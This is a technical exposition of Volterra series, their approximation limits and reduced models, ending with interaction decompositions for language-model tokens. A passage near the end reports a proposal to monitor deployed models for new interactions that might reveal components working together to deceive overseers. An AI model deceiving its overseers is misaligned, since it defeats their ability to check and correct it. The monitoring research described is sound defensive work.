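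Boyd and Chua's theorem applies to any system that has fading memory and is time-invariant, meaning that delaying the input delays the output by the same amount. The inputs must stay within some limit $M_1$ and change no faster than some rate $M_2$. For any error $\epsilon > 0$, there is a finite Volterra series whose output is within $\epsilon$ of the system's output at every moment, for every such input. This guarantee is much stronger than that of a Wiener series, which is accurate only on average. With discrete time steps, the limit on the rate of change is unnecessary, and the approximation can be a polynomial in the last $M$ inputs for some finite $M$.

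The proof relies on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalizes the fact that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. The theorem requires a compact set, in which every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The set of infinitely long input histories is not compact if distance is the largest difference at any time. For example, consider a sequence of histories that each contain the same pulse, one second further into the past each time. The pulse never gets smaller, so no subsequence converges. Under the weighted distance, these histories converge to the zero signal. Boyd and Chua prove that this weighting makes the whole set of allowed histories compact.

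The theorem also requires a family of simple measurements that distinguishes any two histories. Linear filters suffice, because for any two different histories, at least one filter gives different outputs. Stone–Weierstrass then gives a polynomial in the outputs of finitely many filters that approximates the system's present output for all allowed histories. Multiplying out this polynomial gives a finite Volterra series. Since the system is time-invariant, the same polynomial works at every moment.

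Wiener's bank of Laguerre filters, followed by a polynomial, can therefore approximate any system of this kind, a result that Boyd and Chua believe Wiener did not know. But the theorem does not give the polynomial's coefficients, its degree or the number of filters, and the last two may be impractically large. Boyd and Chua write that they "know of no general procedure, based only on input/output measurements" for finding the approximation. The guarantee also holds only for inputs within the chosen limits. The cubic that fits the limiter well up to $x = 2$ gives −2.96 at $x = 4$, where the true output is almost exactly 1.

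The assumption of fading memory is essential, as Boyd and Chua show with a peak detector that outputs the largest value its input has ever had. Given a single pulse of height one, the detector outputs zero before the pulse and one forever after it. A finite Volterra series outputs its constant $h_0$ before the pulse and returns towards $h_0$ long afterwards. So for any $h_0$, the series is wrong by at least a half either before the pulse or long after it.

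The length of a Volterra system's memory can depend on the strength of its input, which is impossible in a linear system. In an example from Boyd and colleagues, the output is $x(t-1) + x(t-2)^2 + x(t-3)^3 + \dots$, and the radius of convergence is one. After the input switches from zero to a constant 0.5, the output comes within 1% of its final value in 7 steps, but after a switch to 0.9 it takes 44 steps. An experimenter who measured the memory with weak signals would underestimate it for strong ones.

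### Kinks

Some systems have fading memory but no exact Volterra series, however weak the input. Boyd and Chua give the example of a signal-strength detector that filters the input, squares it, takes a running average and then takes the square root. For a constant input $a$, the output is $|a|$, which has a corner at zero. A Volterra series cannot reproduce this corner because its response to constant inputs is a power series in $a$, which is smooth at zero.

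An ideal limiter, which is exactly linear up to a threshold and flat above it, has a Volterra series only for inputs below the threshold. That series contains only the linear term, and because its kernels are unique, it cannot include higher-order terms to describe the flat part.

The approximation theorem covers both systems. For the signal-strength detector, everything before the square root is an exact second-order Volterra system, so only the square root needs a polynomial approximation. For constant inputs, this means approximating $|x|$ by even powers of $x$. The table gives the least-squares fits between −1 and 1.

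| Highest degree | Constant | $x^2$ | $x^4$ | $x^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.94 | | |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.64 | −0.82 | |
| 6 | 0.09 | 2.31 | −2.82 | 1.47 |

Each fit is worst at zero, where its error equals the constant term. This error shrinks as the degree rises, but the coefficient of $x^2$ keeps growing, so no limiting value can serve as the system's true quadratic part. The error also shrinks slowly. Even the best polynomial has a maximum error of about 0.28 divided by its degree, so an accuracy of 0.01 requires a degree of about 28.

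Weaker signals do not improve the fit, as the cat's Y cells showed at low contrast. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the quadratic fit becomes $0.019 + 9.4x^2$, and its error relative to the signal is unchanged. Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. It equals $(x + |x|)/2$, so it has the same corner.

### Several responses to the same input

In a conference paper, Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, note that circuits with fading memory form a very wide class but exclude those with "truly nonlinear behavior". A system with several resting states is a simple example. Consider

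$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y - y^3 + x.$$

With no input, the system can rest at $y = 1$ or $y = -1$. A sufficiently strong negative pulse moves it from the upper state to the lower one, where it stays after the pulse ends. Long afterwards, the recent input is zero with or without the pulse, but the output is −1 with it and 1 without it. A model with fading memory has to give nearly the same output in both cases, so it is wrong by about 1 or more in at least one of them. A Volterra series around the upper state can still describe responses to weak inputs that never move the system to the lower state. The Duffing oscillator can also have several resting states, and Boaghe and Billings (2003) point out in *Subharmonic Oscillation Modeling and MISO Volterra Series* that no single Volterra series then covers them all.

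A time-invariant Volterra series also cannot describe a self-sustaining oscillator, such as an electronic clock that runs on a steady supply voltage. If the input is constant, every term of the series is constant, and so is their sum, but the clock's output oscillates.

A similar argument rules out subharmonics, which are responses at a fraction of the input frequency. If the input repeats every $L$ steps, the input history at time $t + L$ is identical to the history at time $t$. Any function of that history alone must then repeat every $L$ steps as well. Pearson (1995), in *Nonlinear input/output modelling*, gives a small system that does not. It doubles its previous output and adds the input, unless the previous output was larger than 2 in absolute value, in which case it outputs the input alone. The input alternates between 1 and −1. Starting from zero, the system produces

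$$1,\ 1,\ 3,\ -1,\ -1,\ -3,\ 1,\ 1,\ 3,\ \dots$$

The input repeats every two steps and the output every six. If the system starts from zero one step later, it produces the same pattern with the signs reversed. The two runs differ at every step from then on, so the effect of the starting time never fades.

Pearson concludes that subharmonics require recursion, in which the present output depends on earlier outputs. Recursion does not always cause them, since the capacitor circuit also feeds its output back, yet its series converges for weak inputs.

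In chaotic systems, the effect of a small disturbance grows instead of fading. One standard example is the logistic map, $y(k) = a\,y(k-1)\,\big(1 - y(k-1)\big)$. At $a = 4$, a small difference between two starting values roughly doubles with each step on average, so a difference of one millionth becomes large after about twenty steps. A model in which the influence of the remote past fades cannot stay accurate for long on such a system.

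Boaghe and Billings found a way to use Volterra models for subharmonics if the experimenter already knows the period of the response. They simulated a driven Duffing oscillator whose output repeated once every three input cycles. A single Volterra series predicted this output very poorly. They then distributed the input over three channels in turn, so that the combined input also repeated only every three cycles, and fitted a third-order series to each channel. The sum of the three series reproduced the output with a normalised mean squared error of 0.3%. For another oscillator, whose response repeated every two cycles, the error was 0.02%. Each model describes one steady response at one input amplitude, and changing the amplitude can move the oscillator to a different response that needs a new model.

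## The growth in coefficients and the models that replaced full kernels

Boyd and Chua's theorem guarantees a finite Volterra model for any time-invariant system with fading memory, but it doesn't limit the number of coefficients, which grows very quickly.

A term of order $n$ multiplies $n$ inputs chosen from the $m$ that the system remembers. An input may appear more than once, and the order of the factors does not matter. To count the choices, write each product as a row of $n$ stars with $m-1$ bars between them. The stars before the first bar show how often $x_1$ appears, those between the first and second bars show how often $x_2$ appears, and so on. With three inputs, $x_1^2$ becomes $\star\star||$ and $x_1x_3$ becomes $\star||\star$. Each product corresponds to one way of placing the $n$ stars among $n+m-1$ positions, so the number of distinct coefficients is

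$$\frac{(n+m-1)!}{n!\,(m-1)!}.$$

| Order | 20 inputs | 100 inputs | 256 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 256 |
| 2 | 210 | 5,050 | 32,896 |
| 3 | 1,540 | 171,700 | 2.8 million |
| 4 | 8,855 | 4.4 million | 183 million |
| 5 | 42,504 | 92 million | 9.5 billion |

The last column is a case from Franz and Schölkopf in which the inputs are the pixels of a 16 by 16 image. The full fifth-order kernel has $256^5$ entries, or about $10^{12}$. Symmetry reduces this to about $10^{10}$ distinct coefficients. Even without noise, solving for that many unrelated coefficients requires at least as many measurements, which would take 110 days at a thousand per second. The sixth-order kernel would have more than 40 times as many distinct coefficients as the fifth.

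### How omitted terms change the ones that remain

Engineers, like the neuroscientists, usually stopped at second degree, as Dodd and Harrison (2002) note in *A New Solution to Volterra Series Estimation*. But a fit to data does not simply lose the omitted terms. Let the columns of $A$ hold the kept products of inputs for every sample, and those of $B$ the omitted ones, with true coefficients $h_A$ and $h_B$. Without measurement noise, least squares gives

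$$\hat h_A = h_A + (A^{\mathsf T}A)^{-1}A^{\mathsf T}B\,h_B.$$

The second part is the best approximation of the omitted terms that the kept terms can produce, and it does not shrink as the recording gets longer.

This is why the linear coefficient fitted to $x - 0.1x^3$ changed sign when the noise became stronger. When the input is symmetric around zero, odd and even orders do not affect each other. Many real inputs, such as light intensity, cannot be negative, and with these inputs all orders affect one another. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line through $y = x^2$ has a slope of 1, although the system has no linear term.

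Leaving out inputs has the same effect if they correlate with the ones that remain. If $y = x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and the two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, fitting $y$ with $x_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1.4. An experimenter can look for such errors by adding one more order or changing the input's amplitude. If the low-order coefficients change by more than their statistical error, they include contributions from omitted terms.

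### Smooth basis functions

Most kernels of physical systems change gradually from one lag to the next and fade at long lags. Wiener's Laguerre functions exploit this. The first is a decaying exponential, and each later one changes sign once more before it dies away. A second-order kernel becomes

$$h_2(i,j) \approx \sum_{a=1}^{M}\sum_{b=1}^{M} \alpha_{ab}\,\psi_a(i)\,\psi_b(j),$$

where $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_M$ are the basis functions. In practice, this means passing the input through $M$ filters and fitting a polynomial to their outputs. With a memory of 100 steps, six filters reduce a third-order kernel from 171,700 coefficients to 56.

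The reduction in coefficients depends on how well the functions suit the system. Laguerre functions describe oscillating kernels poorly. In *Choice of Free Parameters in Expansions of Discrete-Time Volterra Models*, da Rosa, Amaral and Campello (2005) therefore used Kautz functions, which can oscillate as they decay. They approximated a known second-order kernel and measured the error as a fraction of the kernel's squared size. The error was 74% with two functions, 28% with four and 6% with six. Adjusting the decay and frequency of the six functions reduced the error to 0.7%, with 36 coefficients. The adjustment used the true kernel, which an experimenter would not have.

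### Pruned series and amplifier predistortion

Volterra models found a large practical use in radio transmitters. A power amplifier wastes less energy when it runs near its maximum output, but it also compresses strong signals there, producing intermodulation products that spill into neighbouring channels. A predistorter changes the signal beforehand so that the amplifier's distortion cancels the change.

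Suppose the amplifier computes $x - 0.1x^3$. Sending it $x + 0.1x^3$ instead of $x$ gives

$$x - 0.03x^5 - 0.003x^7 - 0.0001x^9.$$

The cubic distortion disappears, and the composition creates weaker distortion of higher degree. The error falls to about a thirteenth at $x = 0.5$, but only to a third at $x = 1$. To find the predistorter for a real amplifier, engineers often fit a model that reconstructs the amplifier's input from its output, then put a copy of the model in front of the amplifier. A polynomial model suits this because its output is linear in its coefficients, so engineers can use least squares to update them as the amplifier warms up.

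Amplifiers also have memory, and a full Volterra model would be too large to update quickly. The memory polynomial keeps only powers of single inputs,

$$y(t) = \sum_{n}\sum_{i} c_n(i)\,x(t-i)^n.$$

With five inputs and degrees up to seven, this reduces the number of coefficients from 791 to 35, not counting the constant. Transmitter software uses complex-valued signals and a slightly different form of the powers. The model is exact if every nonlinearity acts before any filtering. For the filter–square–filter system from the earlier sections, it misses 37% of the variance of the quadratic part when the input is white noise. That system multiplies only adjacent inputs, so a pruned series that also keeps products of adjacent inputs would recover the missing variance.

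The products an engineer can safely drop depend on the device. In *A Fully Probabilistic Tensor Network for Regularized Volterra System Identification*, Kilic and Batselier (2025) mention a predistortion method that assumes most coefficients are negligible, and they caution that this assumption applies only to the system in that study.

### Regularisation and polynomial regression

Regularised estimation keeps all the coefficients but adds a penalty to the squared error. A penalty that increases with the kernel's roughness and with its size at long lags favours smooth kernels that decay. Informative data can outweigh this penalty, but they cannot override a fixed choice of six filters.

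Kilic and Batselier compare several such methods on a pair of connected water tanks, in which a pump fills the upper tank and the output is the water level in the lower one. A third-order model with a memory of 100 steps has 176,851 distinct coefficients, far more than the 1,024 samples in the recording. A method with a penalty of this kind still predicted new data with a root-mean-square error of 0.54, but it took about six and a half hours to run because it handled the coefficients explicitly.

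Polynomial kernel regression avoids that cost. (Here "kernel" means a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and has nothing to do with Volterra kernels.) It relies on an identity that, for two inputs and degree two, reads

$$(x_1z_1 + x_2z_2)^2 = x_1^2z_1^2 + 2x_1x_2z_1z_2 + x_2^2z_2^2.$$

The right side compares every second-degree product of $x$ with the same product of $z$, but the left side needs only one sum and one square. The power $(1 + x\cdot z)^p$ does the same for all degrees up to $p$. The fitted model is a weighted sum of similarities to the $N$ recorded inputs,

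$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\,(1 + x\cdot x_j)^p,$$

and finding the weights means solving $N$ equations, whatever the degree. An exponential in place of the power even gives a series of infinite degree.

Franz and Schölkopf tested this on their 256-pixel case. The simulated system applied one linear filter to the image and raised the result to the fifth power, with 10% measurement noise. The method recovered a recognisable picture of the filter from 2,500 samples, although the fifth-order kernel has 9.5 billion distinct entries.

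However, the method did not determine all those entries. With $N$ samples the model has only $N$ free weights, and the preference for small coefficients sets the rest. The last step computed the estimated fifth-order response to each pixel alone and took its fifth root, which uses only 256 entries and assumes a single filter. Franz and Schölkopf acknowledge that the approach cannot avoid the growth in coefficients when the kernels are not smooth. They add that polynomials predict less well than other similarity functions on many standard data sets, but argue for keeping polynomials because their coefficients convert directly into Volterra kernels and because they show how many inputs interact.

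### Low-rank tensors

A kernel of order $n$ is a table with $n$ indices, or a tensor. Low-rank methods assume that a few products of one-index functions add up to the whole table:

$$h_n(i_1,\dots,i_n) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r^{(1)}(i_1)\,a_r^{(2)}(i_2)\cdots a_r^{(n)}(i_n).$$

This takes $nmR$ numbers instead of $m^n$. If all the functions except one are fixed, the output is linear in the remaining function, so an algorithm can fit each function in turn by solving a small least-squares problem, and repeat until the fit stops improving.

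Batselier, Chen and Wong (2016), in *Tensor Network alternating linear scheme for MIMO Volterra system identification*, used a related format, the tensor train, which links a chain of small tables by matrix multiplication. They tested it on a tenth-degree model with a memory of seven steps, whose full coefficient tensor has 1.07 billion entries, 19,448 of them distinct. They fitted the model to 700 samples in 1.6 seconds, and its predictions for 4,300 further samples were almost indistinguishable from the true output.

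The test was favourable because every kernel was a product of the same function of each lag, $e^{-k_1^2}e^{-k_2^2}\cdots$, so the whole system amounts to one filter with seven weights followed by a polynomial. In a second test, on a simulated radio mixer with noisy output, Batselier and colleagues found that a version of the algorithm that sets the rank automatically tended to overfit. When they required a closer fit, it raised the rank until 5,000 samples were no longer enough.

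The water tanks are a harder test because they can overflow, which adds an abrupt nonlinearity. The table gives Kilic and Batselier's results for third-order models. They took the figures for the two methods without low rank from earlier publications, so the running times are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Assumes fading memory | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on explicit coefficients | yes | 0.54 | 23,400 s |
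| Polynomial regression with a decay penalty | yes | 0.48 | 120 s |
| Low rank, rank fixed at 48 | no | 0.66 | 39 s |
| Low rank, rank learned | no | 0.69 | 13 s |
| Low rank, rank and decay learned | learned | 0.51 | 14 s |

Low rank made the calculation fast, but the accuracy came from fading memory. The last method starts with rank 20 and gives each lag its own penalty, learned from the data. It ended with a rank of two or three and weights that shrank as the lag increased.

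Khoshnan, Petritsch and Bagley (2025), in *Efficient Approximation of Volterra Series for High-Dimensional Systems*, point out that the computation required by the tensor-train algorithm still grows with the sixth power of the number of input channels, so doubling the channels multiplies it by up to 64. They propose training many small models on a few channels each and averaging their predictions. For 100 channels, fifty models with ten channels each would reduce the sixth-power term by a factor of 20,000. But if the channels are chosen at random, about 63% of pairs and 96% of triples never occur together in any model, so the average contains no terms for those interactions.

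The small models partly make up for this through the same bias that truncation causes. Each one adjusts its coefficients to imitate channels it does not receive, which Khoshnan and colleagues call "baking". Let $b$ be the error from simply cutting the full model down to the small ones, and $a$ the change in the predictions that training adds. The squared distance from the full model's predictions is then

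$$\|a+b\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \|a\|^2 + 2\langle a,b\rangle.$$

Khoshnan and colleagues prove that training almost always favors such adjustments, but they leave experiments to future work. The formula shows that the adjustments help only if $a$ opposes $b$ strongly enough to outweigh $a$'s own size. Even where baking improves the predictions, it makes the coefficients misleading about which inputs matter.

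### Cascade models

A cascade model assumes the structure from the start. One filter with 256 weights followed by a fifth-degree polynomial has 262 parameters, including the polynomial's constant. *Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (Billings, 1980) surveyed such block-oriented models alongside the Wiener and Volterra expansions. A filter followed by a nonlinearity is called a Wiener model, and a nonlinearity followed by a filter is called a Hammerstein model. Despite the similar name, a Wiener model is much less general than a Wiener series.

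Input–output data do not determine every part of a cascade. The filter–square–filter example began with $u(t) = x(t) + 0.5\,x(t-1)$ and $v = u + 0.2u^2$. Doubling the first filter's weights and changing the nonlinearity to $v = 0.5u + 0.05u^2$ leaves $v$ the same for every input. Similarly, scaling the nonlinearity's output and dividing the second filter's weights by the same factor leaves the cascade's output unchanged. If the whole system responds three steps late, the delay may lie in either filter or be split between them, because the nonlinearity has no memory. Researchers therefore fix a convention, such as a first filter whose squared weights sum to one, before comparing fitted blocks.

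Franz and Schölkopf cite Korenberg's result that parallel cascades can represent any Volterra model with finite order and memory. For example, two filters and two squares are enough to represent the product $x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. *Modeling Parallel Wiener-Hammerstein Systems Using Tensor Decomposition of Volterra Kernels* (2016) connects such models to low-rank tensors. Parallel cascades add an ambiguity when the nonlinearities are squares, since rotating the filters of a complex cell leaves its output unchanged. At third order and above, this ambiguity usually disappears because the low-rank decomposition of a tensor is unique under mild conditions, apart from the order and scale of its parts.

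Billings (2013), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, objects that block-oriented methods all assume the system belongs to their simple class. Kernels can test that assumption. In a Wiener model, $h_2(i,j)$ is proportional to $h_1(i)\,h_1(j)$. In a Hammerstein model, $h_2$ is zero off the diagonal and proportional to $h_1$ on it. Wan, Dodd and Harrison (2005), in *Identification of Infinite Degree Volterra Series in the Time and Frequency Domains*, simulated a Wiener model with a three-step filter and an S-shaped nonlinearity. Its first-order kernel is 0.2636, 0.4392 and 0.3514, and dividing each entry of the second-order kernel by the matching product of first-order entries gives −1.55. Using polynomial regression of infinite degree on 1,000 noiseless samples, they recovered both kernels with total errors of about 0.0001, which is more than accurate enough for this test.

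A filter on each side of the nonlinearity gives a weaker test. Summing its second-order kernel over one lag gives

$$\sum_j h_2(i,j) = a\Big(\sum_j g(j)\Big)\,h_1(i),$$

where $g$ is the first filter and $a$ the coefficient of the square. The row sums must therefore be proportional to the first-order kernel. In the earlier example they are 0.3, 0 and −0.075, exactly 0.3 times the linear kernel of 1, 0 and −0.25. If measured kernels violate this relation by more than their errors allow, no single cascade of this form fits. Passing the test proves less, since quite different systems can share their first two kernels. The test also works with Wiener kernels, because Gaussian noise changes only the scale of each kernel in a single cascade.

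### Feeding past outputs back in

Recursive models reduce the number of terms without assuming a fixed sequence of blocks. The best known is NARMAX (nonlinear autoregressive moving average model with exogenous inputs), which predicts the present output from past outputs, past inputs and past prediction errors. Including the errors keeps noise in the measured outputs from biasing the coefficients.

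Chen and Billings (1989), in *Representations of non-linear systems*, make the case with a system that adds up the squares of its inputs:

$$y(k) = y(k-1) + u(k-1)^2.$$

The recursive model has two coefficients, both equal to one, while the Volterra series has a second-order kernel with a one at every diagonal lag back to the start. After 100 steps, an experimenter who did not know the structure would have to estimate 5,050 distinct second-order coefficients to discover that all but 100 are zero. The recursive model does not need to store the input history term by term because the past output summarises all of it.

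Another of their examples is a filter followed by a nonlinearity,

$$w(k) = 0.8\,w(k-1) + 0.4\,u(k-1), \qquad y(k) = w(k) + w(k)^3 + \text{noise}.$$

The fitted NARMAX model has nine terms, two of which describe the noise. The filter's response takes 21 steps to fall below 1% of its starting value, and a third-order Volterra model with that memory has 2,024 coefficients, including the constant. Someone who knew the structure of the true cascade would need only four coefficients.

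The circuit with a capacitor and a slightly nonlinear resistor also has a compact description. In small time steps, it is a recursion with three terms, in $y$, $y^2$ and $x$, although its Volterra series has infinitely many terms and diverges for strong inputs.

The number of candidate terms still grows quickly, so selecting terms is central to the method. In the approach Billings describes, an algorithm repeatedly adds the term that explains the most remaining output variance until the model is accurate enough. Billings wants a model that a person can write down and relate to the system, and argues that neural networks are excellent for prediction but do not provide such a model.

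Recursion has its own risks because errors in the output are fed back as well. Critics of polynomial recursions for time series argued that one rare, large noise value could make a stable process diverge in simulation. Chen and Billings replied that this results largely from assuming Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, whereas real noise may well be bounded. A model can also predict one step ahead very accurately from measured past outputs but drift away from the true output when it uses its own predictions, so researchers need to test both kinds of prediction.

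This approach still uses kernels. In his book, Billings computes frequency-domain kernels from fitted recursive models to explain how a system creates harmonics and intermodulation. As in Narayanan's transistor analysis, the kernels follow from a short set of equations, so their entries don't need to be estimated one by one.

Full kernels remained practical where the nonlinearity was weak enough for two or three orders to suffice, or where known structure supplied most of the coefficients. According to Batselier and colleagues, the number of coefficients has restricted their use to weakly nonlinear systems, although the series can represent much more. Tensor methods have relaxed that limit for systems that are low-rank, but have not removed the need for prior knowledge. In *Tensor Network Kernel Machines for Nonlinear System Identification*, Batselier (2026) applies the same algorithms to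 past inputs, past outputs or both. The paper leaves an efficient way to favour smooth, decaying high-order kernels to upcoming work.

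## Interactions between tokens and what makes their decomposition unique

The inputs in the earlier sections were voltages, currents and light levels, which can take any value in a range. A token is a choice from a list. To write a text as numbers, let the indicator $z_{i,a}$ equal one if position $i$ holds token $a$, and zero otherwise. Each position holds exactly one token, so

$$z_{i,a}^2 = z_{i,a}, \qquad z_{i,a}\,z_{i,b} = 0 \ \text{ for } a \neq b, \qquad \sum_a z_{i,a} = 1.$$

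The first two rules remove the convergence problem. Powers of an indicator collapse, and even an exponential becomes linear, because $e^{cz} = 1 + (e^c - 1)z$ when $z$ is zero or one. Any function of a text with $n$ positions is therefore a polynomial of degree at most $n$ in the indicators, however many layers the network has. (This holds only for actual tokens. A series in the embedding vectors can still diverge.)

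The same rules mean that a network's outputs no longer determine its polynomial degree. A network that squares an indicator behaves exactly like one that leaves it alone. The third rule lets content move between token interaction orders as well. Since the indicators at position 2 sum to one,

$$z_{1,a} = \sum_b z_{1,a}\,z_{2,b}.$$

The left side is a first-order term, and the right side is a sum of second-order terms, one for every token that could stand at position 2. A researcher can shift any share of a token's effect from one form to the other without changing any output. Volterra kernels for continuous inputs are ambiguous only in how a weight is split between orderings of the same lags, which is harmless.

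If every combination of tokens can occur, the outputs determine the highest order needed, meaning the smallest $k$ for which the function is a sum of functions of at most $k$ tokens each. How much of the output belongs to each order also depends on the baseline input or reference distribution that the researcher chooses.

Even then, a full expansion is far too large. With 50,000 possible tokens, a text of ten tokens has about 110 billion second-order coefficients. Most studies therefore take one text and let each token be present ($x_i = 1$) or replaced by a neutral placeholder ($x_i = 0$). A text of ten tokens then has only 1,024 versions, but the expansion describes the model's behaviour on that text alone.

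### Two words that matter only together

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates interactions with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the double negative. A simplified model would output 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise, which is the function $x_1$ AND $x_2$.

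With the fully masked text as the baseline, the function is the single product $x_1x_2$, which is purely second-order. With the intact text as the baseline, let $u_i = 1 - x_i$ mark a masked word. The same function becomes

$$1 - u_1 - u_2 + u_1u_2.$$

It now has first-order terms, because masking either word removes the whole output, and the last term corrects for counting the loss twice.

A third option is to mask each word by the flip of a fair coin. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the word is present and $-1$ if it is masked, so that $x_i = (1+s_i)/2$. Then

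$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 s_1 + \tfrac14 s_2 + \tfrac14 s_1s_2.$$

The last three terms are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1/16, so two thirds of the variance is first-order and one third is second-order. Dropping the second-order term leaves the best additive model, $-0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. In this model, each word adds 0.5, even though neither has any effect when the other is masked.

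If each word is present with probability $p$, the first-order share is $2p/(1+p)$, which is 18% at $p = 0.1$ and 95% at $p = 0.9$. As $p$ approaches zero, so does the share, and the expansion becomes the one for the fully masked baseline. A baseline is thus a reference distribution that puts all its probability on one input.

### Baselines and averages

The expansion around a masked baseline is called the Möbius expansion. Write $v(T)$ for the output when only the words in the set $T$ are present. The coefficient of a set $S$ is

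$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),$$

and the output for any set of present words is the sum of $I$ over all its subsets. The coefficients are also known as Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi, who used them to measure what a coalition achieves beyond its smaller coalitions. For two words the formula gives $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$. Engineers do the same subtraction with pairs of pulses to measure a second-order kernel.

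The Hoeffding decomposition, or functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), uses averages over independent inputs instead of a baseline. Its constant $f_0$ is the mean output. The first-order term $f_1(x_1)$ is the mean output for a given $x_1$, minus $f_0$. For two inputs, the second-order term is the remainder, $f - f_0 - f_1 - f_2$. Each term averages to zero over any one of its inputs, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total. For fair coin flips, the decomposition is the expansion in products of $s_i$, called a Fourier expansion. As Xu and colleagues note, every function of $\pm1$ inputs has exactly one such expansion. The expansion in products of zeros and ones is also unique, but it can distribute the same function differently among the orders.

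The terms of Wiener's series are also uncorrelated, but they are sorted by degree. For independent Gaussian inputs, $x_1^2 - s$ is a second-order term for Wiener and a first-order term for Hoeffding, because it involves only one input. The product $(x_1^2 - s)\,x_2$ is third-order for Wiener and second-order for Hoeffding. For inputs that are $\pm1$ with equal probability, squares are constant, so the two classifications agree. The terms of both expansions depend on the input distribution.

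Kang and colleagues give the formula that converts one answer for AND into the other. If $F(T)$ is the Fourier coefficient of the set $T$, with their convention that a present word counts as $-1$, then

$$I(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T).$$

For AND, $F$ is $\tfrac14$ for the empty set and for the pair, and $-\tfrac14$ for each single word. The Möbius coefficient of each word is $-2(-\tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 0$, and the pair's coefficient is $4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 1$.

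The number of terms a function needs also depends on the reference. The table counts the nonzero terms, including any constant, for three functions of ten inputs. Parity is $+1$ if the number of present words is even and $-1$ if it is odd.

| Function | Masked baseline | Intact baseline | Fair coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| OR | 1,023 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Parity | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

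OR describes redundancy. In an example from MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, a classifier still recognises a long French sentence with one word swapped for an English one, because the other words are enough. A claim that a model uses few interactions must therefore also state the reference.

### Words that occur together

Hoeffding's decomposition assumes that inputs are independent, but words are not. "Angeles" rarely appears without "Los", so it is hard to tell from ordinary text whether a model responds to "Angeles" alone or to the pair.

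MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, extend the decomposition to inputs with any joint distribution. They start from the Wick product, which comes from quantum field theory. For two variables with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, it is

$$(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2).$$

The Wick product of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the part of $x_1x_2$ that remains after subtracting its mean and the contribution of each variable on its own. *Scaling limit of a long-range random walk in time-correlated random environment* (2022) notes that, for Gaussian variables, Wick products coincide with the products defined through Wiener's orthogonal terms. For example, the Wick product of three copies of a Gaussian variable $x$ with mean zero and variance $s$ is Wiener's polynomial $x^3 - 3sx$.

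MacLeod and colleagues then replace the product with an arbitrary function $f(x_1,x_2)$. Let $\bar f_1(x_1)$ be the average of $f$ when the first word is fixed and the second is drawn from its own distribution, and define $\bar f_2(x_2)$ likewise. Let $M_{\text{joint}}$ be the average when both words come from the same text, and $M_{\text{ind}}$ the average when they come from separate texts. The generalised Wick decomposition is

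$$f = M_{\text{joint}} + \big(\bar f_1 - M_{\text{ind}}\big) + \big(\bar f_2 - M_{\text{ind}}\big) + \omega,$$

where the interaction $\omega$ is whatever makes the sum exact. If the words are independent, the two averages $M$ are equal and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's.

In the AND example, let each word occur in half of all texts. If the words are independent, the output of 1 for a text with both words splits into $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25$. If they occur together in 40% of texts, it splits into $0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1$. The interaction shrinks from 0.25 to 0.1 because finding the two words together is less surprising. The first-order terms are now correlated, so the total variance is no longer the sum of the variances of the individual terms.

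The Wick decomposition explains the output for one particular text. The generalised cumulant decomposition explains the average output over a distribution of texts. For two inputs it is

$$M_{\text{joint}} = M_{\text{ind}} + (M_{\text{joint}} - M_{\text{ind}}),$$

or $0.4 = 0.25 + 0.15$ in the example. The second part is a generalised covariance, and equals the ordinary covariance when $f$ is a product. With three inputs there are five parts, one for each way of dividing the inputs into groups. Using bars to separate inputs drawn from different texts, the part due to all three together is

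$$\mathbb{E}_{123}f - \mathbb{E}_{1|23}f - \mathbb{E}_{2|13}f - \mathbb{E}_{3|12}f + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{1|2|3}f.$$

The mathematics also applies to components such as attention heads if each receives its own copy of the input. In their post, MacLeod and colleagues propose that developers could monitor a model by measuring interactions on data they have checked thoroughly, then watching for new ones after deployment. A new interaction might reveal, for instance, that parts of the model have begun to work together to deceive its overseers. This requires a fixed reference distribution, since changing the reference would also change the measured interactions.

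### Why there might be few interactions

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ Möbius coefficients, and their sum always reproduces the output exactly. This is only algebra, with as many coefficients as outputs. The expansion becomes informative if most coefficients are close to zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove a limit on the number of large coefficients under three assumptions:

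1. No interaction involves more than $M$ inputs.
2. The average output $\bar u(m)$ over all versions with $m$ unmasked inputs, measured from the fully masked output, never falls as $m$ grows.
3. Masking reduces the average output only gradually, so that $\bar u(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\,\bar u(m)$ for $m' \le m$ and some constant $p$.

The number of interactions of order $k$ with a strength of at least $\tau$ is then at most of the order of

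$$\frac{n^{p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta_k|},$$

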